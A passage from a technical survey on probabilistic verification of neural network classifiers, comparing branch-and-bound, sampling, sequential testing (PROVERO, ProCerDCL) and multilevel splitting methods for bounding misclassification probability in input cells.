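Choosing the boxes more cleverly is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. Counting a network's violations is #P-complete, and Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that listing all the safe regions is at least as hard, since a complete list also yields the count. They add that no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. For errors, this is because such an approximation would have to be zero exactly when there are none, so it would also determine whether any exist.

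An exact count is possible for very small networks. The procedure runs an ordinary verifier on the whole region, halves the region if it contains both correct and incorrect points, and repeats this on each half. With a slanted boundary the halving would never end, so in practice it stops at the precision of the computer's numbers. Marzari and colleagues report exact counts for two networks, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The counts took 234 and 196 minutes. Doing this for a model with thousands of cells would take too long, even in two dimensions.

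### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

Probabilistic verification usually addresses the easier problem of deciding whether the probability of a correct output reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. A method can stop once its lower and upper bounds on that probability are on the same side of the threshold. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies branch and bound to this problem by splitting the input region into boxes. For a cell, reaching a threshold of 0.95 means that λ_i is at most 0.05.

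Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the signs of neurons instead. Their method works as follows:

1. It computes two linear formulas in the inputs, one that never exceeds the margin and one that never falls below it.
2. The probability that the lower formula is positive gives a lower limit on the probability of a correct label. The probability that the upper formula is positive gives an upper limit.
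3. If the threshold lies between the limits, the method chooses a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, and treats the two cases as separate branches.
4. It recomputes the formulas in each branch, along with the probability that an input both belongs to the branch and has a positive margin. Adding these up over all branches gives new overall limits.
5. It continues with the branch that has the widest gap between its limits until the threshold no longer lies between the overall limits.

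In the example cell with δ = 0.1, the lower formula before any split is the constant −0.1, which is never positive and so gives no information about λ_i. PROVEN, a method that Weng and colleagues published in 2019, stops after this first round of bounds, which makes it fast but often inconclusive. BaB-prob then splits on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 ≥ x2, the margin is exactly 0.9 − x1 + x2, and the probability that an input lies in this half and has a positive margin is 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. The other half contributes the same amount, so the total is 0.99 and one split gives λ_i = 0.01 exactly. No finite number of boxes could give this exact value, because the boundary is diagonal and boxes have sides parallel to the axes.

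Like ordinary branch and bound, the method always finishes on ReLU networks, but the order of the splits affects how long it takes. The condition "this neuron's input is positive" is a linear inequality in the network's inputs only if the method has already fixed the signs of the relevant neurons in earlier layers. Otherwise the method can only approximate the condition, which widens the gap. One version of BaB-prob therefore works through the layers from front to back. The other considers splits whose conditions are nearly exact and picks the one it estimates would tighten the margin most. Wang and Tsiotras found that the front-to-back order generally did better on fully connected networks, and the other version on convolutional ones, sometimes with a hundredth of the splits.

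#### Success rates

Wang and Tsiotras tested the methods on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, with Gaussian noise on the inputs, a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per problem. The table shows the share of problems each method settled, with average times in brackets. The BaB-prob results are from its more successful version on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Splitting on inputs | Splitting on neurons (BaB-prob) |
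|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0% (0.03 s) | 100% (0.08 s) | 95.0% (21 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% (0.03 s) | 92.5% (15 s) | 48.4% (64 s) |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 35.3% (0.01 s) | 41.5% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| ReluSplitter, MNIST networks | 784 | 18.8% (0.02 s) | 18.8% (98 s) | 100% (2 s) |
| CIFAR-100, medium networks | 3,072 | 49.0% (0.2 s) | 7.0% (112 s) | 57.0% (57 s) |

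Splitting on inputs does best on two of the benchmarks with few inputs but falls far behind on those with 30 or more. Splitting on neurons is less sensitive to the number of inputs but more sensitive to the size of the network. On MNIST networks that Wang and Tsiotras trained themselves, BaB-prob settled all 30 problems for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, in a quarter of a second on average. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, it settled 57 per cent, and the average time was 65 seconds. Splitting on inputs settled 33 per cent of the problems for the smaller network and 7 per cent for the larger one.

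These problems were easier than assessing a cell. For the MNIST networks, each problem compared the correct class with only one randomly chosen competitor, whereas λ_i counts errors in favour of any other class. The noise was also slight, with 99.7 per cent of it inside a ball of radius 0.02, compared with the radius of 0.3 that Dong and colleagues used for their regions around MNIST images. The competition benchmarks also excluded networks too large for the graphics card's memory.

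#### The sampling inside BaB-prob

Step 2 needs the probability that a random input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. In the example cell this is the area of a polygon. With hundreds of inputs an exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random points. Their soundness theorem assumes exact probabilities. Because they used estimates, the verdicts in the table carry a statistical confidence instead, which was above 99.99 per cent for more than 99.5 per cent of the problems that BaB-prob settled.

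That figure is approximate, because the formula for the confidence requires the true probabilities of the branches and Wang and Tsiotras use estimates instead. The formula also treats the stopping point as fixed in advance, although the program keeps checking its estimates and stops when they look good enough. For a threshold of 0.95 these simplifications probably matter little, because the estimates are often far from the threshold.

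They would matter for the low error rates that safety applications require. Suppose the threshold is 0.999999, so the claim is λ_i ≤ 0.000001. Even if all 100,000 points were classified correctly, the same formula would give a confidence of only about 14 per cent. An assessor who wants a proof, or a very low limit, has to compute the probabilities exactly or draw far more points.

### Boxes that follow the boundary

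Boxes avoid this problem for many common distributions, because their probabilities are easy to calculate. With independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, keep the boxes and choose the cuts more carefully. ("Hull" is their name for a box whose probability is easy to compute.)

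Their program always works on the unsettled box with the highest probability. It draws random points in the box, runs the network on them and discards most of those whose outputs are far from the boundary between correct and incorrect. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points, a standard statistical technique that makes a series of cuts, each on a single input, so that the points on each side have outputs as similar to one another as possible. The cuts divide the box into smaller boxes, and CROWN tries to prove each one wholly correct or wholly incorrect. Because the random points determine only where the program cuts, an unlucky sample widens the range without making it wrong, and the guarantee is not statistical.

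Li and colleagues tested the program on nine ACAS Xu networks with five inputs subject to Gaussian noise. Its ranges for the probability of a safe output were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. For one network the range was [0.9233, 0.9721], so between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent of inputs violate the property. ProbStar, an earlier tool that attaches probabilities to star sets, produced ranges 0.046 to 0.120 wide in 145 to 747 seconds. Ordinary branch and bound, which halves the longest side of a box each time, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. The comparison slightly favours the new program because Li and colleagues chose its settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine.

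Ordinary branch and bound failed under a stricter stopping rule than the one used in the table above, where splitting on inputs settled 92.5 per cent of the ACAS Xu problems in 15 seconds on average. Wang and Tsiotras needed only enough precision to compare a probability with 0.95, and could stop early when the answer was clear. Li and colleagues required splitting to continue until no unsettled box had a probability above 0.00001. The reliability model needs a value for λ_i, which requires precision closer to that of Li and colleagues, unless a coarse upper limit is enough for most cells.

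The program already had difficulty with nine inputs. On a controller that lands a simulated rocket, it took 13 to 34 seconds, but its ranges for four problems were between 0.079 and 0.652 wide, and the widest rules out little. ProbStar's ranges for the same problems were between 0.357 and 0.832 wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that growth in the number of boxes is still a problem for their method in the worst case. They also found that some boxes that barely touch the boundary still need many cuts.

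### Adding sampling to the bounds

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) is an early proposal for combining proof and sampling. A verifier first computes a region guaranteed to contain every violation, though it may also contain many correct inputs. The method then samples at random only from that region to estimate what share of its probability the violations account for. In the paper, a violation is a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ too much, but the idea also applies to errors in a cell. Mangal and colleagues had not yet tested their algorithm when they published it.

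Combining proof with sampling works well for the example cell. For δ = 0.001, the 69 boxes above confine all errors to two corner squares with a total area of 0.0000076. About 13 per cent of the points in those squares are errors, so a few hundred random points are enough to estimate this share. Multiplying it by the area gives an estimate of λ_i. Only the share depends on the sample, so even if the sample is misleading, the proofs that no errors lie outside the squares and that λ_i is at most 0.0000076 still hold. The benefit depends on how well the verifier can confine the errors to a small region, which is hard with many inputs.

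#### ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper, replaces the proof for each box with a sample. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. If all of them are correct, it labels the box safe, and if all are violations, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on the parts, down to a minimum size ε.

The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If less than a fraction R of a box is classified correctly, the chance that n independent random points are all correct is below R^n. For R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, this is about 0.00000002. The sample size is large enough even if the method tests thousands of boxes, since about 3,250 points per box keep the overall confidence at 99.9 per cent for up to 10,000 boxes.

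The "safe" label is therefore statistical. There is a probability of up to 0.1 per cent that at least one box labelled safe contains more than 0.5 per cent errors, and even when all the labels are right, each safe box may contain up to 0.5 per cent errors. In the example cell with δ = 0.001, all 3,500 points are correct in 99.65 per cent of runs, and ε-ProVe then labels the whole cell safe. That label is consistent with ε-ProVe's guarantee, because far more than 99.5 per cent of the cell is correct, but it supports only λ_i ≤ 0.005, not λ_i = 0.

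On the two small networks that took 234 and 196 minutes to count exactly, ε-ProVe needed less than half a second. It labelled 78.50 and 43.69 per cent of the input region safe, compared with exact values of 79.1 and 44.46 per cent. But an assessor who only needs λ_i is better off sampling the whole cell without boxes. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 64.72 per cent of the region safe after 61 seconds, while Marzari and colleagues obtained an estimate of 67.59 per cent from a million random points in 0.6 seconds. Unlike this sampling, ε-ProVe also locates the safe regions, which can help a developer decide where to retrain the network.

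#### PT-LiRPA

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use samples earlier, when computing the verifier's bounds. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines that depend on the range of its input. Proved ranges are often much wider than the true ones, especially in later layers, which makes the final bounds loose. Their method, PT-LiRPA, instead runs random inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest values observed at each neuron as its range. These ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the lines fit more tightly.

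However, the upper line can fail for inputs that take a neuron outside its observed range. Suppose that in the example cell with δ = 0.001 the sampled values of x1 − x2 run from −0.94 to 0.94. The upper lines for the two ReLUs then add up to 0.94, and the calculation gives a margin of at least 0.999 − 0.94 = 0.059, so the method would wrongly report that the cell contains no errors. The lines hold for 99.64 per cent of the cell, but all the errors lie in the other 0.36 per cent, in the corners that the sample missed.

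PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee has the same form as ε-ProVe's, namely that the final bounds hold for at least a fraction R of the region with confidence ψ. Only the neuron ranges are statistical, and the linear algebra that follows the sampling is exact. A positive bound therefore means λ_i ≤ 1 − R with confidence ψ. For a single neuron with ψ and R both at 0.99, the published formula requires 459 random inputs. This is Wilks's formula for a one-sided limit, but PT-LiRPA samples both ends of the range, for which his two-sided formula requires 662. With many neurons, the method must divide the permitted failures among them, and for 100 neurons the published formula already requires about 92,000 inputs per neuron.

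This gives little information about λ_i for the effort involved. If 459 random inputs from the cell all receive the correct label, that supports λ_i ≤ 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, and it requires no bounds on any neuron.

Marzari and colleagues aim for a stronger result. They use extreme-value theory to bound how far a neuron's true minimum and maximum can lie beyond the sampled ones, and conclude that the sampled ranges hold with high probability for every input in the region. On this basis, they report that PT-LiRPA certifies regions with a radius up to 3.62 times that of worst-case verifiers, at a confidence of at least 99 per cent. Their result depends on an assumption about how a neuron's values are distributed near their extremes, because sampling alone cannot support a claim about every input.

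## Random sampling inside a cell

Simple random sampling treats the network as a black box. The assessor draws n independent inputs from the cell, runs the network on each and counts the errors. If there are k errors, the estimate of the cell misclassification probability λ_i is k/n.

Over many repetitions, the estimates average to λ_i, with a standard deviation of √(λ_i(1 − λ_i)/n). In the example cell with δ = 0.1, where λ_i = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.003 for n = 1,000, so a typical run finds between 7 and 13 errors. When errors are rare, the standard deviation divided by λ_i is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of errors. Reducing the standard deviation to about 10 per cent of λ_i therefore requires about 100 expected errors, which means 10,000 inputs if λ_i is 0.01 and 100 million if it is one in a million.

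### Exact bounds

The usual confidence interval around k/n is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors in n independent draws. Suppose that 1,000 inputs drawn from the example cell include 10 errors. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is then 0.0183, the value of λ_i at which a sample of this size would contain ten or fewer errors 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower limit is 0.0048, the value at which it would contain ten or more errors 2.5 per cent of the time.

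The interval misses λ_i in at most 5 per cent of repetitions, whatever the values of λ_i and n. This guarantee describes the procedure, so it does not give a 95 per cent probability that λ_i lies in one particular interval.

If the sample contains no errors, only an upper limit is of interest. The chance that n independent inputs are all correct is (1 − λ_i)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 per cent bound

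λ_i ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a thousand sampled inputs are all classified correctly, then λ_i ≤ 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million correct inputs. For 99 per cent confidence, these figures rise to 0.0046 and about 4.6 million. When δ = 0.001, λ_i is one in a million, so a bound of 0.003 is true but about 3,000 times too high.

Even 3 million inputs may not be enough to support a bound of one in a million, because the rule requires the model to classify every one correctly. If λ_i is one in ten million, the chance of at least one error is still 26 per cent, and a single error raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

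### Input dimension and network size

These formulas do not depend on the number of input dimensions or the size of the network. A proved central box gave no useful bound for a cell of 784-pixel images, but if the network correctly classifies all 299 images sampled at random from that cell, we can conclude that λ_i ≤ 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, as we could for a cell with two input dimensions.

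A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs the assessor needs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports similar behaviour for another sampling-based method, applied to networks that label every pixel of an image. The method's running time depended mainly on the sample settings and the time the network takes per input, and only slightly on how many pixels varied and by how much.

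Sampling also requires only forward passes (ordinary runs of the network from input to output), so the assessor doesn't need the weights or gradients, and the network can contain components that no verifier supports.

Another advantage is that the assessor can sample the exact program that will run in the product, so the result includes rounding effects. The test then has to use the same settings as the product. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether a compiler, which translates a network into faster code, has changed the network's predictions. In two of the paper's test settings, processing images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 5 of about 50,000 decisions.

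### The normal approximation in the reliability model

Zhao and colleagues do not use exact bounds in their two-dimensional examples. They compute a mean and a variance for each cell. The mean is k/n, and their variance formula simplifies to

(k/n)(1 − k/n)/(n − 1)

They combine these figures with the means and variances of the operational masses Op_i and treat the total λ as normally distributed. The 97.5 per cent upper bound is then the estimated mean plus 1.96 standard deviations.

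If a cell's sample contains no errors, the sample mean and variance are both zero. Every term that the cell contributes to the variance of λ contains one of these two factors, so the cell adds nothing to the estimate or to its uncertainty, even if its operational mass is large and the sample has only two inputs.

The table shows how often a nominal 97.5 per cent upper bound falls below the true value of 0.01 for the example cell with δ = 0.1. This should happen at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

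| Inputs sampled | Normal approximation too low | Exact bound too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |
| 300 | 19.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 1.0% |

With 100 inputs, the approximation fails only when the sample contains no errors. With 300, it also fails when the sample contains exactly one error, because the bound is then 2.96/300, or about 0.0099.

The defect matters less for a total over many cells. The estimated variances are about right on average, and Dong and colleagues point out that a sum of many terms is closer to a normal distribution. But the normal approximation is still unsafe if a few cells contain most of the operational mass, or if the classifier is so good that the samples contain hardly any errors.

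The column headed "variance" in Zhao and colleagues' results appears to contain standard deviations. For the running example, they give a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. That bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, since 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. Treating 0.000004 as the variance gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of about 0.0088, which is much too high. The bounds for their two other two-dimensional datasets also follow only if the listed variance is the standard deviation. Dong and colleagues reprint all three rows.

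For images, Zhao and colleagues report no variance, because Webb and colleagues do not supply one for their estimator. Dong and colleagues give a variance for images, but it covers only the uncertainty from evaluating a random selection of regions. They assume that the sampling error inside each region is negligible.

The assessor can correct this for a single cell by replacing the normal bound with the exact one. After 1,000 correct inputs, the 97.5 per cent upper bound is 0.0037 instead of 0. The bound never reaches zero, however many correct inputs the assessor adds, and only a proof can justify a value of zero. The exact method gives a bound but no variance, so the assessor cannot use the model's variance formula and has to combine the cells in another way.

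### Testing against a threshold

Often the assessor only needs to know whether λ_i is below some limit θ, and can test this directly with the binomial calculation. For example, an assessor with θ = 0.02 might find 10 errors in 1,000 inputs. If λ_i were above 0.02, the chance of 10 or fewer errors would be at most about 1 per cent, so the assessor can accept λ_i ≤ 0.02 at the 5 per cent level. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same calculation to certify rules for stopping a language model's reasoning early.

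A fixed sample size takes more samples than necessary when the early results already settle the question. Sequential testing, which *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) traces to Abraham Wald's work in 1945, checks the results one by one and stops when they are conclusive. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two candidate values, for example λ_i = 0.02 and λ_i = 0.01. The ratio starts at 1. Each misclassification doubles it, because misclassifications are twice as likely under the first value, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the test is allowed a 5 per cent chance of choosing wrongly under either value, it stops when the ratio passes about 19 or falls below 1/19. About 290 correct labels in a row are enough to choose 0.01.

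*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which the sequential test needs about 58 trials on average to distinguish a success rate of 0.95 from one of 0.85, compared with 184 for a standard fixed sample. This comparison somewhat overstates the sequential test's advantage, because the fixed sample also estimates the rate to within 0.1.

The stopping rule must account for repeated checks of the upper bound. Suppose λ_i is exactly 0.01 and an assessor recomputes the ordinary 95 per cent upper bound after every input, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.01. If sampling continues long enough, the bound is certain to fall below 0.01 at some point, even though the claim λ_i < 0.01 is false.

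#### PROVERO

PROVERO, which Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, applies threshold testing to neural networks. The user chooses a threshold θ and two error parameters. The tolerance η sets how far above θ the probability may lie before "yes" counts as a wrong answer, and q is the permitted probability of a wrong answer. (The paper writes δ for q, but δ already has a meaning in the example cell.) The guarantee has two parts:

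- If λ_i ≤ θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − q.
- If λ_i > θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − q.

Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

The basic step is a test that distinguishes λ_i ≤ a from λ_i > b, for two values a < b. It draws

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/q′)

inputs, where q′ is the share of q allotted to this test, and compares the proportion of errors with a cut-off between a and b. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample proportion is likely to stray from the true probability. A wide gap between a and b needs few inputs, so PROVERO begins with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test is conclusive. If none is, it finishes with an expensive test on the narrow gap from θ to θ + η.

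For the example cell with δ = 0.1, let θ = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.01. The run would normally go as follows:

1. The first test uses the gap from 0 to 0.05 and draws 284 inputs. It returns "yes" only if there are no errors, which happens in about 6 per cent of runs.
2. The next test uses the gap from 0.06 to 1 and draws 28 inputs. It would return "no" if 8 or more were errors, which practically never happens when λ_i is 0.01.
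3. The third test uses the gap from 0.025 to 0.05 and draws about 3,940 inputs. It returns "yes" if at most 3.7 per cent are errors, which is almost certain.

The total is about 4,260 inputs, compared with about 38,000 for the test on the narrow gap alone. But the Chernoff bounds are loose, and a single sample of 400 inputs with an exact 99 per cent bound would establish λ_i ≤ 0.05 in more than 99 per cent of runs.

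#### Results on large networks

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 networks, from small classifiers of handwritten digits to five large photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons. They ran nearly 37,000 combinations of image and region size. PROVERO failed to reach a verdict in under 5 per cent of the digit cases and under 2 per cent of the photograph cases. ERAN, a verifier of the time, timed out on all five large networks. On the digits, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images once each pixel could change by more than 0.05. Whenever ERAN proved a region free of errors, PROVERO also returned "yes".

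ERAN's proof is a stronger result than a "yes" from sampling because it means λ_i = 0. In the stricter of the two digit settings, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" supports only λ_i ≤ 0.0011, which is eleven times the threshold θ.

Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer samples in this setting than a direct estimate. But their direct estimate uses 55 million inputs regardless of θ, which is far more than necessary. PROVERO's median was 83,121 samples, which matches the combined sample sizes of all eleven tests in the full sequence. The first ten tests, which could only have returned "no" with θ below η, were therefore inconclusive in the typical run. Under the exact rule, 4,185 correctly classified inputs would support λ_i ≤ 0.0011 with the same 99 per cent confidence, and 46,050 would support λ_i ≤ 0.0001.

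#### A single test with valid early stopping

ProCerDCL draws inputs one at a time, without the sequence of gaps, and updates a lower and an upper bound on the error probability. It stops with "yes" if the upper bound is at most θ or "no" if the lower bound exceeds θ + η. If it reaches a maximum sample size first, it returns "none". Its guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's, because a "yes" supports λ_i ≤ θ itself, and both "yes" and "no" count as errors when λ_i is between θ and θ + η.

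To allow for repeated checks, the tool can use Clopper–Pearson intervals and divide the permitted error among all the checks. At its default settings (θ = 0.01, η = 0.005 and a 1 per cent error probability), it makes at most 22,105 checks. It then needs 1,523 correct inputs to return a "yes" for a cell with no errors, whereas an assessor who checks only once needs 459. The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value. This reduces the number of inputs needed to about 850.

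Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on a different task, which was to find the largest region around an image in which the error probability stays below 1 per cent. PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as their tool, and 2.3 to 2.4 times as many as a version of their tool with PROVERO's looser guarantee. They also checked their tool on cases with known probabilities. It gave no wrong verdicts in 10,000 runs outside the range from θ to θ + η, and one wrong verdict in 2,000 runs inside it. Near the threshold, it returned "none" in 88 to 100 per cent of runs.

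Even with early stopping, small probabilities require many samples. When Li, Zhang and colleagues lowered θ from 0.001 to 0.0001, the average sample size in one setting rose from about 36,000 to 1.6 million. They suggest methods designed for rare events, such as multilevel splitting, as future work.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to this kind of claim for a different reason. They find it confusing to combine a tolerated error rate with a confidence level, because the result is a probability of a probability, and each extra parameter needs its own justification. The objection is stronger against threshold tests, which require θ, η and q, than against a Clopper–Pearson bound, which requires only a confidence level. The bound is also more useful for the reliability model, which requires a number for each cell.

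### Dependence on the sampled distribution

The main objection to random sampling is that its result holds only for the distribution that the assessor sampled. In the example cell, 10 errors in 1,000 uniform inputs give an interval of 0.0048 to 0.0183, but the misclassification probability under the density 4·x1·(1 − x2) is 0.0187, which is outside that interval. Sampling 100,000 uniform inputs would make the problem worse, because the interval would shrink to about 0.0094 to 0.0106 and the assessor would be more confident in the wrong figure.

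Uniform sampling almost never produces some common changes to images. It varies each pixel independently, whereas a change in lighting brightens or darkens all the pixels together. In a cell of 784-pixel images, the probability that a uniform sample has every pixel above its central value is about 10^−236. A network could therefore misclassify every slightly brighter image in the cell without affecting the estimate.

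Zhao and colleagues reply that other distributions can easily replace the uniform one if there is evidence for them. They are right about the calculation. PROVERO and ProCerDCL accept any distribution the user can sample from, and Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced only the sampling step to handle random word substitutions and changes in a small patch of an image. The exact bounds also remain valid because they require only independent draws.

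Evidence for a particular distribution is harder to obtain because cells are small. Few recorded inputs fall into any one cell, and many cells contain none.

Knowing only a bound on the true density can still help. If the true density is nowhere more than M times the uniform density, the true misclassification probability is at most M times the probability under uniform inputs. For example, the density 4·x1·(1 − x2) never exceeds 4, so an upper limit of 0.0183 for uniform inputs becomes 0.073, which is above the true value of 0.0187. This method is useful only with few input variables. If each of 784 independent pixels has a density of up to 1.1 times the uniform one, M can be as large as 10^32.

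Wang and colleagues instead search for an unfavourable distribution by training a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to produce as many errors as possible within the permitted range of changes. They then estimate the error rate by sampling from the trained mixture. On three sets of photographs, this gave higher error rates than the usual uniform and Gaussian distributions did. But the search covers only mixtures with a limited number of components and may miss a worse distribution, so the estimated error rate is not an upper bound on λ_i.

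## Multilevel splitting and other estimators for rare errors

When errors are rare, simple random sampling needs many inputs because each correctly classified input only adds to the total count. Multilevel splitting also uses the margins of those inputs, which measure how close they are to being misclassified. It estimates the fraction of inputs in the cell that have a small margin, then the fraction of those that have a still smaller margin, and so on down to a margin of zero. Kahn and Harris published the idea in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Structural engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation.

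### The algorithm

The version that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks chooses its levels as it goes along:

1. Draw N random inputs ("points") from the cell and compute their margins.
2. Set a level L so that the worst 10 per cent of the points have margins of L or less. If that would make L negative, use zero instead.
3. Record the share of points with margins at or below L. This is 0.1, except at the last level, where it may be larger.
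4. Discard all the other points and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N points again.
5. Move every point M times. For each move, propose a small random change to the input. Accept it if the new input is in the cell and its margin is still at or below L. Otherwise leave the point where it is.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new points. Once the level has reached zero, stop and multiply the recorded shares.

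The product is an estimate of λ_i because, for levels L_1 > L_2 > … > L_K = 0,

P(g ≤ 0) = P(g ≤ L_1) × P(g ≤ L_2 | g ≤ L_1) × … × P(g ≤ 0 | g ≤ L_(K−1))

Each factor is around 0.1, which a sample of moderate size can estimate well.

The moves in step 5 form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each position depends only on the one before. Without these moves, the N points would be about ten copies of each survivor. The acceptance rule above is for uniformly distributed inputs. For other distributions, the Metropolis–Hastings rule also compares the densities at the old and new positions. In both cases, the chain's position depends less and less on its starting point, and its distribution approaches that of a fresh random input from the part of the cell with margins of at most L.

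In the example cell with δ = 0.001, the share of inputs with a margin of at most t is (t + 0.001)². The first level is near 0.3152, because 0.3162² = 0.1. The next levels are near 0.0990, 0.0306, 0.0090, 0.0022 and 0, and the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In a real run the levels vary slightly, and sometimes the sixth is just above zero, so the algorithm needs a seventh with a share close to 1.

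Suppose one of the copies is at (0.90, 0.10) after the first level, where the margin is 0.199. A move to (0.86, 0.16) raises the margin to 0.299, but the algorithm accepts it because this is still below the level, 0.3152. It rejects a move to (0.82, 0.18), where the margin is 0.359. The chain has to spread over the whole region below the level rather than search for the lowest margin, because otherwise the next share would be wrong.

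### Cost in one cell

Each proposed move requires a forward pass. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the settings that Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, one round of moves takes 10 million passes. Six levels have five rounds between them, so the example takes about 50 million. (The published algorithm also moves the points after the last level, which provides a varied set of misclassified inputs but is not needed for the estimate.)

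If every round produced independent points, the standard deviation divided by λ_i would be about √(9K/N) for K levels with probability 0.1 each. For K = 6 this is 7.3 per cent. Simple sampling would need about 185 million inputs to match that precision. The table gives the same calculation for other values of λ_i.

| λ_i | Levels | Forward passes, splitting | Relative standard deviation | Forward passes, simple sampling of equal accuracy |
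|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 10 million | 4.2% | 55,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 30 million | 6.0% | 2.8 million |
| 0.000001 | 6 | 50 million | 7.3% | 185 million |
| 10^-12 | 12 | 110 million | 10.4% | 93 trillion |

At these settings, splitting is wasteful for errors more common than about one in 100,000. Its advantage is less than fourfold at one in a million but more than 800,000-fold at one in 10^12. Reducing the number of moves to M = 100 would cut the splitting figures to a tenth and make splitting worthwhile for more common errors, but the copies would stay closer to their originals.

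Dong and colleagues, who used splitting for their image cells, give its computational complexity as n_3 log n_1, where n_3 is the number of samples per level and 1/n_1 is the probability to be estimated. For the example this gives 10,000 × 6 = 60,000 passes, far below the actual 50 million, because the formula leaves out the M moves per point. Webb and colleagues include these moves and give a complexity proportional to N × M × K. Dong and colleagues also measured running times, which include the moves. Their model took 0.43 seconds per cell on MNIST and 6.74 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On the two-dimensional examples, with simple sampling, it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds.

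Cells without errors take the most computation. In the safe variant of the example cell, where the lowest margin is 0.2, the levels fall towards 0.2 and never reach zero, so the original algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore added a threshold, P_min, and the algorithm stops and returns zero when the running product falls below it. With P_min = 10^-12, it runs through about a dozen levels before stopping on a safe cell, twice as many as it needs to find errors with a probability of one in a million.

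### Tests against simple sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a problem that verifiers could already solve completely. The benchmark has 500 properties for a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 172 of them can be violated. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Simple sampling with 10^10 inputs per property missed 8 of the 172, and violations of those 8 were probably rarer than about 3 in 10^10. A typical splitting run took around 3 seconds, and a simple sampling run about 3 minutes.

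Thirty runs of splitting gave almost identical estimates. These agreed with simple sampling wherever it had found enough violations for a comparison, which for the more detailed checks meant probabilities above about 3 in 10 million. Splitting also found rarer violations and gave repeatable estimates of their probabilities, but there was no reference value to check those estimates against.

The next networks classified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves, so Webb and colleagues tried up to 2,000. A splitting run took a few minutes, while simple sampling with 5 billion inputs took about twenty. The largest network, a DenseNet with around 2 million parameters, classified photographs from CIFAR-100.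 Memory limited N to 300, but the estimates still agreed with those from 5 million simple samples. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, and simple sampling took about an hour. Here too, the agreement covers only regions where errors were common enough for simple sampling to find.

Another experiment followed an MNIST classifier through 100 rounds of training designed to make it provably robust. Splitting could track the error probability throughout training in regions of three sizes. The verification method used for the training ran out of memory on the two larger sizes, and on the smallest until round 32. The training made the classifier more robust to changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

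### Where splitting goes wrong

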